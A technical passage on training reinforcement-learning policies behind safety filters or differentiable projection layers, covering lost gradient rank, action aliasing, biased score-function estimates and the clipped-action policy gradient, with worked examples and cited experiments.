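In the running example, a critic slope of (1, 1) reaches the policy as (0, 0) because the Jacobian $M$ removes the component normal to the boundary. The amount of gradient a policy loses depends on how many constraints are active at the executed action.

Suppose the action has $m$ components and $k$ constraints are active, with positive multipliers and linearly independent gradients. The columns of $N$ span the $m-k$ directions along the boundary, so $M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top$ has rank $m-k$. Each independent active constraint removes one dimension from the gradient. Curvature can change the strength of the remaining signal but cannot restore the lost directions.

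If an action has two components, one active constraint leaves only the gradient along the boundary, and a corner, where two constraints meet, leaves none. If an action has one component, any correction removes the whole gradient. The pendulum in the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues has a single torque as its action, so whenever the filter corrects a proposed action, that state contributes nothing to the update.

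Losing a dimension can be harmless. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to distribute 760 bikes among 95 docking stations. The action gives each station's share of the bikes. The shares must sum to 1, and each has a minimum and a maximum. When only the sum constraint is active, the derivative of share $i$ with respect to proposal $j$ is $1 - 1/n$ for $i = j$ and $-1/n$ otherwise, where $n$ is the number of stations free to change their share. This matrix has rank $n-1$. The policy can still move bikes between stations, because the lost direction would only change the total, which is fixed. But a station at its minimum or maximum has a derivative of zero and no longer counts toward $n$. If only one station is still free, $n$ is 1 and the last derivative is $1 - 1 = 0$.

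Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, named this the zero-gradient problem. They use the term when the gradient is lost completely, meaning that the proposed action is outside the safe set and no small change to the policy's weights alters the executed action. In the simplest case, the action is a single number that must be non-negative. The projection of a proposed action $u$ is then $\max(0, u)$, the rectified linear unit common in neural networks, and a policy that proposes a negative number gets no gradient. Markgraf and colleagues also use the term when only part of the gradient is lost.

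### A policy that stays at (1, 1)

Let the return be $-(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, where $a$ is the executed action. The best action is (0, 0), which is safe and earns 0. The policy proposes (1, 1), so the system executes (0.5, 0.5) and earns −0.5. The critic's slope there is (−1, −1), which points directly toward the best action. But this slope is normal to the boundary, so multiplying it by $M$ gives zero, and the policy keeps proposing (1, 1).

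Other starting points lead to the same executed action. The proposal (1.5, 0.5) projects to (1, 0), where the critic's slope is (−2, 0), and the gradient that reaches the policy is (−1, 1). As long as the proposal is unsafe, every update lowers one component and raises the other by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. A policy that starts with a sum of 2 ends at (1, 1), and one that starts with a sum of 6 ends at (3, 3). In both cases, the system executes (0.5, 0.5), the best action on the boundary.

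A similar result holds for any convex safe set. By the KKT conditions, the correction $u - \tilde u$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $G$, and $N^\top G = 0$. For every critic slope $v$, therefore,

$$(u - \tilde u)^\top M v = 0$$

The gradient for the proposal is always perpendicular to the correction. A step in that direction cannot bring the proposal closer to a convex safe set, because the distance to the set is a convex function whose gradient lies along the correction. The distance stays the same along a flat boundary and increases slightly with every finite step outside a disc. If a policy could set its output in each state independently, the gradient from a safety layer alone would never make an unsafe proposal safe.

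### Wrong, uninformative or fatal

In the example, the gradient is correct. The system executes (0.5, 0.5) whether the policy proposes (0.99, 0.99) or (1.01, 1.01), so the derivative of the return is zero. Discussions of this problem often confuse three separate claims: that the gradient is wrong, that it is uninformative, and that learning fails.

The gradient is wrong when the critic trains on executed actions but the policy update uses the critic's slope at the proposed action. One method that Bhatia and colleagues tested does this. The critic has no data at unsafe actions, and Bhatia and colleagues call its values there "theoretically undefined and practically ill defined". Lin and colleagues describe the same mismatch in their standard DDPG baseline, which projects actions without differentiating through the projection.

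A wrong gradient can still lead to a good policy. If the critic in the example happened to continue the quadratic beyond the boundary, its slope at (1, 1) would be (−2, −2) and the policy would move straight to the optimum. In the bike-sharing task, the mismatched method, with an added penalty on constraint violations, lost about 81 customers per test episode for lack of bikes, compared with 175 for an existing planning method. A version that also had a penalty but passed the gradient through an approximate projection lost about 69.

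With a safety layer, the gradient is correct but can carry no information about better actions inside the safe set. This matters if $g^\top v$ is negative, where $g$ is the gradient of the active constraint, because the policy then loses the signal that moving the executed action inwards would raise the return. If $g^\top v$ is positive, the lost part of the slope points out of the safe set, where the action cannot go anyway.

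The second case is typical when the best safe action is on the boundary. Suppose the return is the negative squared distance from the executed action to (1.5, 0.5), so that the best safe action is (1, 0). At the proposal (1, 1), the critic's slope is (2, 0), which reaches the policy as (1, −1). The proposal moves to (1.5, 0.5) and the system executes (1, 0). Training stops there because the return is the highest a safe action can earn, but the policy still proposes an unsafe action, and the correction is still (0.5, 0.5), the same as at the start.

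### Noise and shared weights

When the best action is inside the safe set, exploration noise can help only if it is large enough to carry proposals into the interior. DDPG usually explores by adding random noise to the proposed action. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each component, about 8% of the noisy proposals around (1, 1) have a sum below 1 and so reach the interior. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically none do.

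But even the larger noise only improves the critic. The policy update uses the slope and the Jacobian at the policy's own proposal, without noise. At (1, 1), that Jacobian still removes the slope towards (0, 0), however well the critic has learned that smaller actions earn more. (A random policy can benefit directly, because its update does not use the Jacobian.)

Other states are more likely to help, since one network produces the proposals for all of them. Suppose the limit on $a_1 + a_2$ is 1 in state A and 3 in state B, the return is $-(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$ in both, and a very simple policy proposes the same action everywhere. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero in state A, but the proposal is within the limit in state B, where the gradient is (−2, −2). The update from B lowers the proposal in both states. Once the sum drops below 1, the gradient in state A also lowers the proposal.

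The same sharing can do harm. If the best action in state B were (1.5, 1.5), the updates would push the proposal in state A further outside the safe set, and A's own gradient would not oppose them. Real networks can distinguish between states, so the influence is weaker than in this example, but it can still help or harm. The outputs within a single state also share hidden layers, so an update meant to lower one component and raise the other equally may change their sum, though only if some gradient remains.

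How much this helps presumably depends on how often the filter intervenes. On the pendulum, Markgraf and colleagues found that TD3 with a safety layer reached an average return of −10.5, compared with −11.5 when the filter was part of the environment. The filter corrected the trained policy only about four times per test episode on average, so most states still supplied a full gradient. On their other tasks, where the filter intervened far more often, several runs with the layer failed to converge. Walter and colleagues accordingly list a full-rank Jacobian as desirable in a safety mechanism, but not required.

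### Action aliasing and the flat critic

If the filter is part of the environment, the policy update doesn't contain $M$ and the critic trains on proposed actions, so the mismatch described above doesn't arise. The signal across the boundary still disappears if the critic is accurate.

The signal across the boundary disappears because many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Let $b$ be a point on the boundary of a convex safe set. The normal cone at $b$ contains every vector $n$ with $n^\top(a - b) \le 0$ for all safe actions $a$. They show in Lemma 2 that every unsafe proposal $b + \zeta n$, with $\zeta > 0$ and $n$ in the normal cone, projects to $b$.

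At (0.5, 0.5), the cone is a single ray, so the aliased proposals are $(0.5 + \zeta,\ 0.5 + \zeta)$. At a corner, the cone is a wedge. Adding the limit $a_1 \le 0.2$ creates a corner at (0.2, 0.8), and all proposals of the form $(0.2, 0.8) + s\,(1, 1) + t\,(1, 0)$ with non-negative $s$ and $t$ project to it. The proposal (1, 1) is one of them, with $s = 0.2$ and $t = 0.6$, which are the two multipliers from the KKT conditions.

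Their Lemma 3 states the consequence for the critic: all these proposals have the same value. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

$$q(x,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(x') \mid x, u\,\right]$$

The system receives only $\Phi(x,u)$, so the proposal affects the probabilities of $r$ and $x'$ only through the executed action. The value $v(x')$ depends on the next state and on the policy's later behaviour, which the current proposal doesn't change. Two proposals with the same projection therefore have the same expectation on the right-hand side, so the proposals have equal values. Their advantages are also equal, because each is the proposal's value minus $v(x)$. The argument fails if the reward depends on the proposal in any other way, for instance if the designer subtracts a penalty for the size of the correction.

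Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. It is closely related to the lost rank of the projection. For the same policy behaviour, let $q_{\text{env}}$ be the exact value of a proposed action and $q_{\text{layer}}$ the exact value of an executed action. Then $q_{\text{env}}(x,u) = q_{\text{layer}}(x, \Phi(x,u))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_u\, q_{\text{env}}(x,u) = M\, \nabla_{\tilde u}\, q_{\text{layer}}(x,\tilde u)$$

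With exact critics, the two arrangements give a deterministic policy the same gradient. One multiplies by the projection's Jacobian explicitly, while in the other the Jacobian is already included in the critic's gradient with respect to the action.

Real critics are approximations, and their errors can restore a slope where the true value is flat. In the quadratic example, consider the proposals $(t, t)$. The true value is $-2t^2$ up to $t = 0.5$ and a constant −0.5 beyond it. A straight line fitted by least squares to the true value at points spread evenly between $t = 0$ and $t = 2$ has a slope of about −0.2 everywhere. At (1, 1), where the true slope is zero, this critic moves the policy towards (0, 0). A neural network can follow the curve much more closely, but it may also smooth over the kink at $t = 0.5$, especially early in training or where data are sparse.

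A critic's errors cannot help a safety layer in the same way, because the layer calculates $M$ directly from the constraints and removes the part of any critic slope that is normal to the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues therefore conclude that the zero-gradient problem always affects a layer in the policy, whereas the flat critic causes trouble only if the value estimate is accurate enough.

Relying on these errors is risky. If the true value increases up to the boundary and is constant beyond it, the same smoothing produces an outward slope, and the policy proposes increasingly unsafe actions without increasing the return. In the example where the error helps, making the critic more accurate removes the benefit.

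### Fifty updates in a single state

Markgraf and colleagues illustrated both effects by freezing a system in one state. They trained a critic network on random actions in that state and replaced the policy network with two adjustable numbers, the components of the action. They then updated these numbers 50 times by gradient descent on a loss computed from the critic's output.

In one illustration, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to stabilize itself with two thrusts. The best action was safe, and without a filter the updates reached it. With the filter in the environment, the proposals never entered the safe set, and even the projection of the final proposal missed the best action. With the layer in the policy, the executed action also missed it because it did not move in the direction normal to the boundary, much like the policy stuck at (1, 1).

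The other illustration was a navigation task in which a robot chose a two-dimensional acceleration and an obstacle lay between it and its goal. The best action overall was unsafe, and the best safe action was on the boundary of the safe set. With the filter in the environment, the policy ended up proposing an unsafe action in the normal direction from the best safe action, so the filter would execute roughly that safe action. With the layer, the policy got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

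The running example can reproduce this failure. Suppose the limits are still $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ and $a_1 \le 0.2$, and the return is the negative squared distance to (1, 0). The best safe action is (0.2, 0), on the boundary, with a return of −0.64. A policy that starts at (0, 2) executes (−0.5, 1.5), where the critic's slope is (3, −3). This slope runs along the boundary, so all of it reaches the policy. The proposal moves to (0.7, 1.3), where the executed action reaches the corner (0.2, 0.8). One small step further, the second constraint has a positive multiplier and the Jacobian is zero. The critic's slope at the corner is (1.6, −1.6), and moving down the other edge would still raise the return, but the policy stays there with a return of −1.28. Having the optimum on the boundary therefore avoids the zero-gradient problem only if no corner stops the policy on the way.

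These illustrations show the mechanism, but not how often it stops a complete training run. They use only one state and no network, so updates from other states could not move the proposal.

### Early reports of failed training

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana's *OptLayer* (2017) is often cited for the zero-gradient problem, although their failed run had a different cause. They used their projection layer, also called OptLayer, to train a simulated six-joint industrial arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, under 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. They trained a stochastic policy with trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

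They compared four ways of updating the network over 7,000 episodes:

| Executed action | Action used in the update | Episodes to an average reward of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 |
| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 |
| Corrected | Corrected | Never reached |
| Corrected | Proposed with a penalty, then corrected | 3,250 |

The arm never collided in the runs that executed corrected actions. Putting the filter in the environment (second row) worked. In the third row, the algorithm treated each corrected action as if the policy had drawn it. Pham and colleagues believe this failed because the corrected actions were initially too far from the proposals to represent the policy.

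A Gaussian policy with mean (1, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never draw (0.5, 0.5), so the score for that action is −50 in each component, compared with a typical size of about 10 for the actions it does draw. A good outcome pulls the mean strongly towards (0.5, 0.5), and a bad one pushes it away just as strongly. This gradient is wrong, rather than correct but missing a component. The update does not use the projection's Jacobian, although Pham and colleagues made OptLayer differentiable with future end-to-end training in mind.

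Bhatia and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that the OptLayer gradient alone does not lead to efficient learning, and say they had the same problem with their own projection layer. Their experience is more relevant, because they used DDPG with a deterministic policy and did pass the gradient through the layer. They mention the failure only in passing, and attribute it to early proposals being very far from the feasible set. To fix it, they added a penalty on infeasible proposals to the policy's training objective.

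Distance alone does not weaken the gradient along a flat boundary, but it makes proposals more likely to project to a corner, where they lose their whole gradient. Around a polygon, the proposals that project to one edge form a strip that stays as wide as the edge, while the wedges that project to the corners widen with distance. Most proposals far from the polygon therefore land on a corner. In higher dimensions, distant proposals likewise mostly project to corners and edges with many active constraints.

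Lin and colleagues measured the gradient on both sides of the projection while training DDPG with OptLayer to distribute 150 bikes among five stations, each with room for 35. The gradient with respect to the executed action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the proposed action was close to zero for most of training, and the policy made almost no progress. The feasible set helps explain why. The stations have only 25 spare places, and each corner of the set has four full stations and ten bikes at the fifth. Any proposal that gives one station at least 25 fewer bikes than each of the others projects to a corner.

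In another of their tasks, the policy assigned data rates to nine paths through a communication network. With OptLayer, it finished with a low return even though it began by proposing low rates that mostly respected the link capacities. It raised the rates to earn more, and its proposals then exceeded the capacities more often. Lin and colleagues attribute the low return to inaccurate critic slopes at infeasible actions. But when the gradient passes through the layer, the critic's slope is taken at a feasible action, so lost rank in the layer's Jacobian seems at least as likely a cause.

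Lin and colleagues' two robot tasks suggest that the shape of the safe set affects whether differentiating the projection helps. In one, a two-joint arm had to keep its torques inside a disc. A disc has no corners, so the gradient always keeps one of its two dimensions. DDPG with OptLayer, which differentiates the projection, finished with an average return of −7.25, better than the −11.15 of DDPG with an undifferentiated projection. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer unsafe proposals. The other task limited the total power of six joints on a running robot, which gives a safe set with many corners and edges. There, OptLayer finished at 1,399, and the version without differentiation reached 2,747. The tasks differ in many other ways and each average comes from five random seeds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

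## Random policies: probability piled on the boundary and biased gradients

Most of the stalled runs described so far used deterministic policies, whose update with a safety layer multiplies the critic's slope by the projection's Jacobian. A random policy can learn without that Jacobian. Its update multiplies an advantage by the score, the direction in weight space that makes a sampled action more likely. With a filter, each step has two actions, the one the policy drew and the one the system received, and the algorithm has to compute the score for one of them. Using the executed action generally biases the gradient, even though that action earned the reward, because projection piles probability on the boundary of the safe set.

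### From a bell curve to a spike

Suppose the action is a single number with the limit $a \le 1$, and the policy draws its proposals from $N(2, 1)$, a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The projection replaces every proposal above 1 with 1 and leaves the others unchanged. About 84% of proposals exceed 1, so the executed action equals exactly 1 with probability of about 0.84. The remaining 16% of the probability is spread over values below 1, following the left tail of the Gaussian.

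An ordinary density can't describe such a distribution, because a density gives probabilities as areas under a curve, and the area above a single number is zero. Gros and colleagues call the distribution "Dirac-like", after the Dirac delta, an idealized spike with no width and an area of 1.

When an action has more than one component, probability can collect on lines and surfaces as well as points. In the running example, suppose the proposals scatter around (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each component. About 92% of them break the limit $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$, and the projection moves them onto the boundary line. They spread out along the line, so no single point on it has positive probability. But a line has no area, so a density over the plane would give the whole line a probability of zero. Corners can produce point masses. If the example also requires $u_1 \le 0.2$, the projection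 sends about 46% of all proposals to exactly (0.2, 0.8).

The score is the gradient of a log density, so an executed action on the boundary has no score in the ordinary sense. A program can still put that action into the Gaussian's formula, but the result measures how the density of *proposing* exactly 1 changes with the weights. The system receives 1 whenever the policy proposes 1 or more, and the probability of such a proposal changes differently.

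### Score the proposal, value the execution

Gros and colleagues avoid the missing density by using each action for a different factor. In their Proposition 2, the score belongs to the proposed action $u$ and the advantage to the executed action $\tilde u$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,\tilde u)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\right], \qquad \tilde u = \Phi(x,u)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage function of the policy and projection together, and the average runs over the states that the filtered system visits.

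Their proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation. An interior-point version of the problem drops the constraints and adds a cost that rises to infinity at the boundary, weighted by a small number $\tau$. For the limit $a \le 1$, it minimizes

$$\tfrac12 (a-u)^2 - \tau \log(1-a)$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, a proposed action of 2 becomes an executed action of about 0.990, and a proposed action of 3 becomes about 0.995. Different proposals now give different executed actions, so the map has an inverse and the executed action has a density. By the change-of-variables formula, this density is the Gaussian's density at the original proposal times a determinant that measures how much the inverse map stretches space.

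Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The determinant depends on the constraints and the proposal but not on the policy's weights, so its term has zero gradient with respect to $\theta$. Only the Gaussian's score at the original proposal remains. Gros and colleagues then let $\tau$ go to zero, which turns the approximation into the exact projection. They do not separately show that the gradients converge along with the actions.

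Proposition 2 also has a shorter proof that does not use a limit. If we treat the filter as part of the environment, the policy's action is the proposal $u$, which has an ordinary Gaussian density. The standard policy gradient theorem then applies, with the score and advantage of the proposal. Since the system receives only $\Phi(x,u)$, the advantage of proposing $u$ equals the advantage of executing $\Phi(x,u)$, and substituting one for the other gives Proposition 2. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the same identity for any fixed transformation between the policy and the system. The identity does not require a convex safe set or linearly independent constraint gradients.

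Both arguments assume that the filter does not depend on the policy's weights $\theta$. Some predictive filters break this assumption because they compare the planned trajectory with what the policy would do, so the map from proposed to executed actions changes with $\theta$. Gros and colleagues restrict their result to filters whose extra cost term is independent of the weights. In their simulated example, which satisfies this condition, a two-dimensional state must stay inside a disc of radius 1, and the predictive filter has a slightly wrong model of the dynamics. They trained only with the correct estimator, so the example does not show how much a biased one would worsen performance.

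### The clipping example in numbers

The bias can be calculated exactly in the one-dimensional case. Let the return equal the executed action, so that the best possible return is 1 and the average is 0.917. Slightly raising the mean of the proposals raises the return from each proposal below 1 by the same amount. Proposals above 1 are still projected to 1, so their returns don't change. The true gradient of the average return with respect to the mean is therefore the fraction of proposals below 1, which is 0.159.

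With a variance of 1, the score is $u - 2$ for the proposed action and $\tilde u - 2$ for the executed action. The table shows the average gradient estimate with each score, first using the raw return and then subtracting the mean return as a baseline.

| Action in the score | Raw return | Return minus 0.917 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Executed | −0.925 | 0.068 |

Without a baseline, computing the score at the executed action gives a gradient estimate with the wrong sign. Each clipped sample has a return of 1 and a score of −1, because the executed action is below the mean, so the update lowers the mean towards that action. With the baseline, the estimate has the right sign but is only 43% of the true gradient.

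Subtracting a baseline does not change the average of the correct gradient estimator, because the scores of the proposed actions average zero. The scores of the executed actions average −1.083, so with them any nonzero baseline shifts the average estimate. A programmer can check for this error by averaging the scores over many samples in a fixed state. If the average stays away from zero, the algorithm is scoring the wrong action.

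The estimate would be exact with a baseline of 1, the return at the limit, because the clipped samples would have zero advantage and their wrong scores would not matter. This may explain why implementations that score executed actions sometimes learn anyway. When most proposals end at the same boundary point, the average return is close to the return there, so the bias is small. But if the policy's standard deviation is small, the wrong scores are very large, as they probably were in the failed run by Pham and colleagues, so even a small advantage can cause a big error.

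### A milder zero-gradient problem

The true gradient of 0.159 comes entirely from proposals that need no correction. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient with respect to the mean $m$ is the average of what a safety layer would pass back for each proposal:

$$\nabla_m\, \mathbb{E}\left[q(x,\tilde u)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[M(u)\, \nabla_{\tilde u}\, q(x,\tilde u)\right]$$

In the clipping example, $M$ is 0 for 84% of the proposals and 1 for the rest, and the critic's slope is 1 everywhere. The score estimator gets the same average without calculating $M$.

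The gradient can become very small even with a random policy. Markgraf and colleagues write that the vanishing gradient problem does not apply to random policies, which is true in the sense that the Jacobian never enters the update. But with proposals from $N(4, 1)$, the gradient drops to 0.0013, because only about one proposal in 740 is below the limit. In the running example with a best action of (0, 0), the signal across the boundary also depends on how often the noise moves a proposal into the safe set.

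The filter also affects the standard deviation, which policies often learn too. In the clipping example, the derivative of the average return with respect to the standard deviation is −0.242. It is negative because less noise means fewer executed actions below the optimum. Training therefore reduces the noise while it pushes the mean further past the limit, and both changes make safe proposals rarer. This does no harm while 1 remains the best action, but if the task changes and a smaller action becomes better, the policy has little data from which to discover it.

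Projecting the policy's mean before sampling makes the gradient depend on the projection's Jacobian again. Markgraf and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues (2021) that projects the mean, draws a sample around the result and projects again, since the sample may also be unsafe. In the clipping example, the mean moves from 2 to 1 before sampling. The derivative of the projected mean with respect to the original mean is zero, so the original mean gets no gradient, however much noise the policy adds afterwards. The distribution of executed actions still has a point mass at the limit.

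### Removing noise with the clipped distribution

Scoring the proposal gives the right average but adds noise. In the clipping example, the proposals 1.2 and 3.5 both lead to the executed action 1 and the same return, but their scores are −0.8 and 1.5, so one sample lowers the mean and the other raises it. These differences average out over many samples but can obscure the true gradient in a small batch.

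Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, remove this noise for actions with an upper and a lower limit. Their estimator, CAPG, keeps the ordinary score for proposals between the limits. For a proposal above the upper limit $\beta$, it uses the gradient of the log probability of exceeding that limit, and it treats the lower limit the same way. The average stays correct because

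$$\int_\beta^\infty \pi_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \, du = \nabla_\theta \int_\beta^\infty \pi_\theta \, du = P_\beta\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\beta$$

where $P_\beta$ is the probability of a proposal above $\beta$. The left side is the total score of all clipped proposals. The right side gives each of them the same score, $\nabla_\theta \log P_\beta$, which is the average of their individual scores. Replacing varying numbers with their average cannot increase the variance. Fujita and Maeda prove that the variance stays equal only if the ordinary score is already constant beyond each limit, which is not the case for the mean of a Gaussian.

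For the proposals from $N(2, 1)$, every clipped action gets a score of 0.288. This is the correct score for the executed action if we treat its probability as a point mass at the limit and a density below it. CAPG therefore scores the executed action under that action's own distribution.

How much CAPG reduces variance depends on the baseline. With raw returns, it reduces the variance of a single-sample estimate from 0.717 to 0.187. With the mean return subtracted, the variance barely changes, from 0.320 to 0.317. The reduction is proportional to the square of the boundary action's advantage. This square is 1 with raw returns but only 0.083², or about 0.007, with the mean subtracted. An accurate baseline can therefore remove much of the noise that CAPG would, especially when the filter clips most proposals.

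Fujita and Maeda first tested CAPG on problems with no state changes, where the best action was zero and the limits were −1 and 1. With batches of five samples and the average reward as the baseline, CAPG learned faster in every setting they tried, including one with 100 action components. The advantage grew when the initial policy had a larger variance or a mean further from the optimum. With batches of 100, the learning curves were hard to tell apart.

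They then trained simulated robots on ten standard tasks with TRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler algorithm that also limits how far each update changes the policy. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds and 1 million time steps. In the text, they report significant improvements on three tasks for PPO and seven for TRPO, but at their stated threshold, the p-values in their results table give seven for PPO and four for TRPO. The table fits better with their remark that the choice of estimator affected PPO more. They attribute this to PPO's small batches of 64 actions, compared with 5,000 for TRPO.

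The gains were largest on a humanoid robot with 17 joints. Over 10 million steps, CAPG raised the average return during training from 3,107 to 3,650 with PPO and from 2,744 to 3,353 with TRPO. On a task where the humanoid had to stand up, PPO did slightly worse with CAPG over 10 million steps, though the difference just missed the threshold for statistical significance.

CAPG for vectors assumes that each component has its own limits and independent noise, so it does not directly cover a limit on a sum, as in the running example. But if both components have the same noise level, we can rotate the coordinates so that one axis runs along the boundary and the other across it. The noise along the two axes is still independent, and the filter clips only the second coordinate. With mean (1, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.5, every proposal that the filter moves onto the line gets a score of 0.32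 across the boundary, compared with a typical size of 2 for the usual scores in that direction.

Eisenach and colleagues extend the variance result to general transformations and drop the assumption of independent components. They show that the variance removed is the part of the score that varies among proposals with the same executed action. Their experiments did not use safe sets; the policy proposed a vector, and the system kept only its direction. On a navigation task, the new estimator had roughly half the variance of the ordinary one and learned faster. In a video game, the policy trained with it won more often and earned a higher return. For a safe set with many constraints, the main obstacle is computing the probability of landing on each face and corner. These probabilities usually have no simple formula, whereas the proposal's score is always easy to compute.

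### Which action to record

A program can record the proposed action, the executed action or both, and the right choice depends on how the algorithm uses the record. PPO divides the probability density of the recorded action under the new policy by its density under the old one, and limits the incentive to move this ratio outside a range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose PPO records the executed action 1 from the policy $N(2, 1)$, and an update moves the mean to 2.1. The probability of executing 1 rises from 0.841 to 0.864, a ratio of 1.03, but PPO uses the ratio of the Gaussian densities at 1, which is 0.90. The error grows as the standard deviation shrinks. With a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the mean from 2 to 2.01 lowers the density ratio at 1 to 0.37, although the filter still clips practically every proposal. Recording the proposal avoids this problem, as does CAPG, which Fujita and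 Maeda implement by replacing the log density of a clipped action with the log probability of clipping.

Mixing the two records causes an error even before the first update. Suppose the program stores the log density of the proposal 2 but saves the executed action 1, and later evaluates the policy at the saved action. With a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 0.61, even though the policy has not changed.

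Soft actor-critic (SAC) rewards randomness by adding the policy's entropy to the return. For a continuous action, entropy is the average of minus the log density. When the filter is part of the environment, SAC measures the entropy of the proposals, including randomness that the projection removes. In the clipping example with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with mean 1 loses 0.40 of the best return on average because of its noise, while a policy with mean 4 loses only 0.0004. Both policies have the same entropy, so the entropy reward favors keeping the noise, and the return favors moving the mean far outside the safe set, where the noise does almost no harm. In practice, SAC squashes its proposals into a box, which limits how far outside the safe set they can be.

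Fixing this by measuring the entropy of the executed actions is difficult. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that SAC then needs the probability density after the mapping to allowed actions. The usual formula divides the proposal's density by the determinant of the mapping's Jacobian. For a projection, that determinant is zero whenever a constraint with a positive multiplier is active, so the entropy is not defined. They note that SAC is easy to combine with a filter in the environment but requires nontrivial changes when the mapping is in the policy.

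*A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar difficulties when the allowed set consists of rotations. Some rotation representations, such as quaternions, require the policy's output to lie on a curved surface. PPO and TD3 can project the policy's mean onto that surface. SAC applies its squashing function after sampling, so a component that the projection had set to 1 would shrink to about 0.76, and the policy could not produce some orientations. The researchers therefore left the projection to the environment, and they reported problems with the entropy term for quaternions and rotation matrices.

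Off-policy algorithms such as DDPG, TD3 and SAC also store transitions and reuse them many times. If the stored actions are the proposed ones, the critic learns what each proposal leads to under the filter in use at the time. Changing the filter makes these records outdated, because the same proposal can now lead to a different executed action. Records of executed actions stay valid, because executing the same action in a given state still has the same effect.

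A critic trained only on projected actions is unreliable at unsafe proposals, so every policy update has to project its proposals too. In tests by Kasaura and colleagues with TD3 and SAC on simulated robots, simply recording the proposed actions instead worked about as well as specialized algorithms. Differentiable layers did not outperform this approach and could be slow to run.

With a filter in the environment, an off-policy algorithm can also store a corrected step twice, once with the proposed action and once with the corrected one. If the filter changes (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), then proposing (0.5, 0.5) would have led to the same reward and next state, because the filter leaves that action unchanged. The second record is therefore a correct extra example for the critic. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO cannot use it this way, because the policy did not draw that proposal.

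The effect of the recording choice is hard to isolate in experiments because the type of filter also matters. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of enforcing safety, using five learning algorithms on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that had to stabilize itself. All three kept the system safe, but replacement performed best on average, ahead of projection. A replacement filter discards the unsafe proposal and executes either a random safe action or one from a backup controller. With a backup controller, all unsafe proposals in a state lead to the same action, so there is more aliasing than with projection. The replacement also may not resemble the proposal, so scoring it as if the policy had drawn it is especially risky.

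### When both arrangements make the same updates

For some algorithms, the choice between a filter in the environment and a safety layer makes no difference at all. Markgraf and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 1 for random policies trained with a state critic $v(x)$ and generalized advantage estimation. This method first calculates how much better each step turned out than the critic expected:

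$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(x_{t+1}) - v(x_t)$$

It then adds up these surprises from the current step on, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on later rewards rather than on the critic. Neither formula contains an action.

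The updates match if both arrangements start with the same weights and the same random numbers. The policies then draw the same proposals, the filters execute the same actions, and the system returns the same rewards and states, so the advantage estimates are identical. The policy update multiplies these estimates by the score of the proposed action, directly when the filter is in the environment and by Proposition 2 when it is a safety layer. The state critic also trains on the same states and rewards. Both arrangements therefore still have identical weights after one update, and the argument repeats for every later update. Accordingly, the two arrangements achieved the same return in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm of this kind.

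The A2C update never uses the projection's Jacobian, so an A2C user has no reason to differentiate through the projection. Doing so would only add the extra computing time that Markgraf and colleagues measured for safety layers.

The lemma does not cover DDPG or TD3, whose deterministic policies are trained using the critic's slope with respect to the action. It also does not cover random policies trained with an action critic $q$, where one arrangement trains $q$ on proposed actions and the other trains it on executed actions. The expected gradients agree if both critics are exact, but two imperfect networks trained on different inputs will generally give different updates. SAC is an example of this second case, and it also differentiates its critic and adds an entropy term.

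Markgraf and colleagues also exclude PPO from their analysis because its modified objective would need a longer derivation, but the same step-by-step argument seems to apply if PPO uses a state critic and computes its ratio from the proposed actions in both arrangements. It should also hold for TRPO if the limit on each update applies to the distribution of proposals. That limit is stricter than the same limit on the distribution of executed actions. For example, when the mean of the clipped policy moves from 2 to 2.1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which TRPO uses to measure change, is 0.005 between the proposal distributions but only 0.0023 between the distributions of executed actions. An implementation that measured the change in executed actions, or that used CAPG's score in only one of the two arrangements, would no longer make identical updates.

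## When learning behind a filter still finds the best safe policy

Two arrangements that make identical updates reach the same policy, but that policy may still be poor. To judge it, we need to know the best return any policy can earn while the filter corrects its actions, and how this compares with the best return any safe policy can earn.

Once the filter counts as part of the system, the policy faces a new problem, the filtered decision process. The original problem gives each state $x$ and action $u$ an expected reward $r(x,u)$ and a distribution $p(x' \mid x,u)$ over next states. In the filtered process, the policy may propose any action, but the reward and the next state come from the projected one:

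$$r_\Phi(x,u) = r(x, \Phi(x,u)), \qquad p_\Phi(x' \mid x,u) = p(x' \mid x, \Phi(x,u))$$

If the filter is correct, no proposal can cause a violation, so the algorithm can maximize the return without any constraint.

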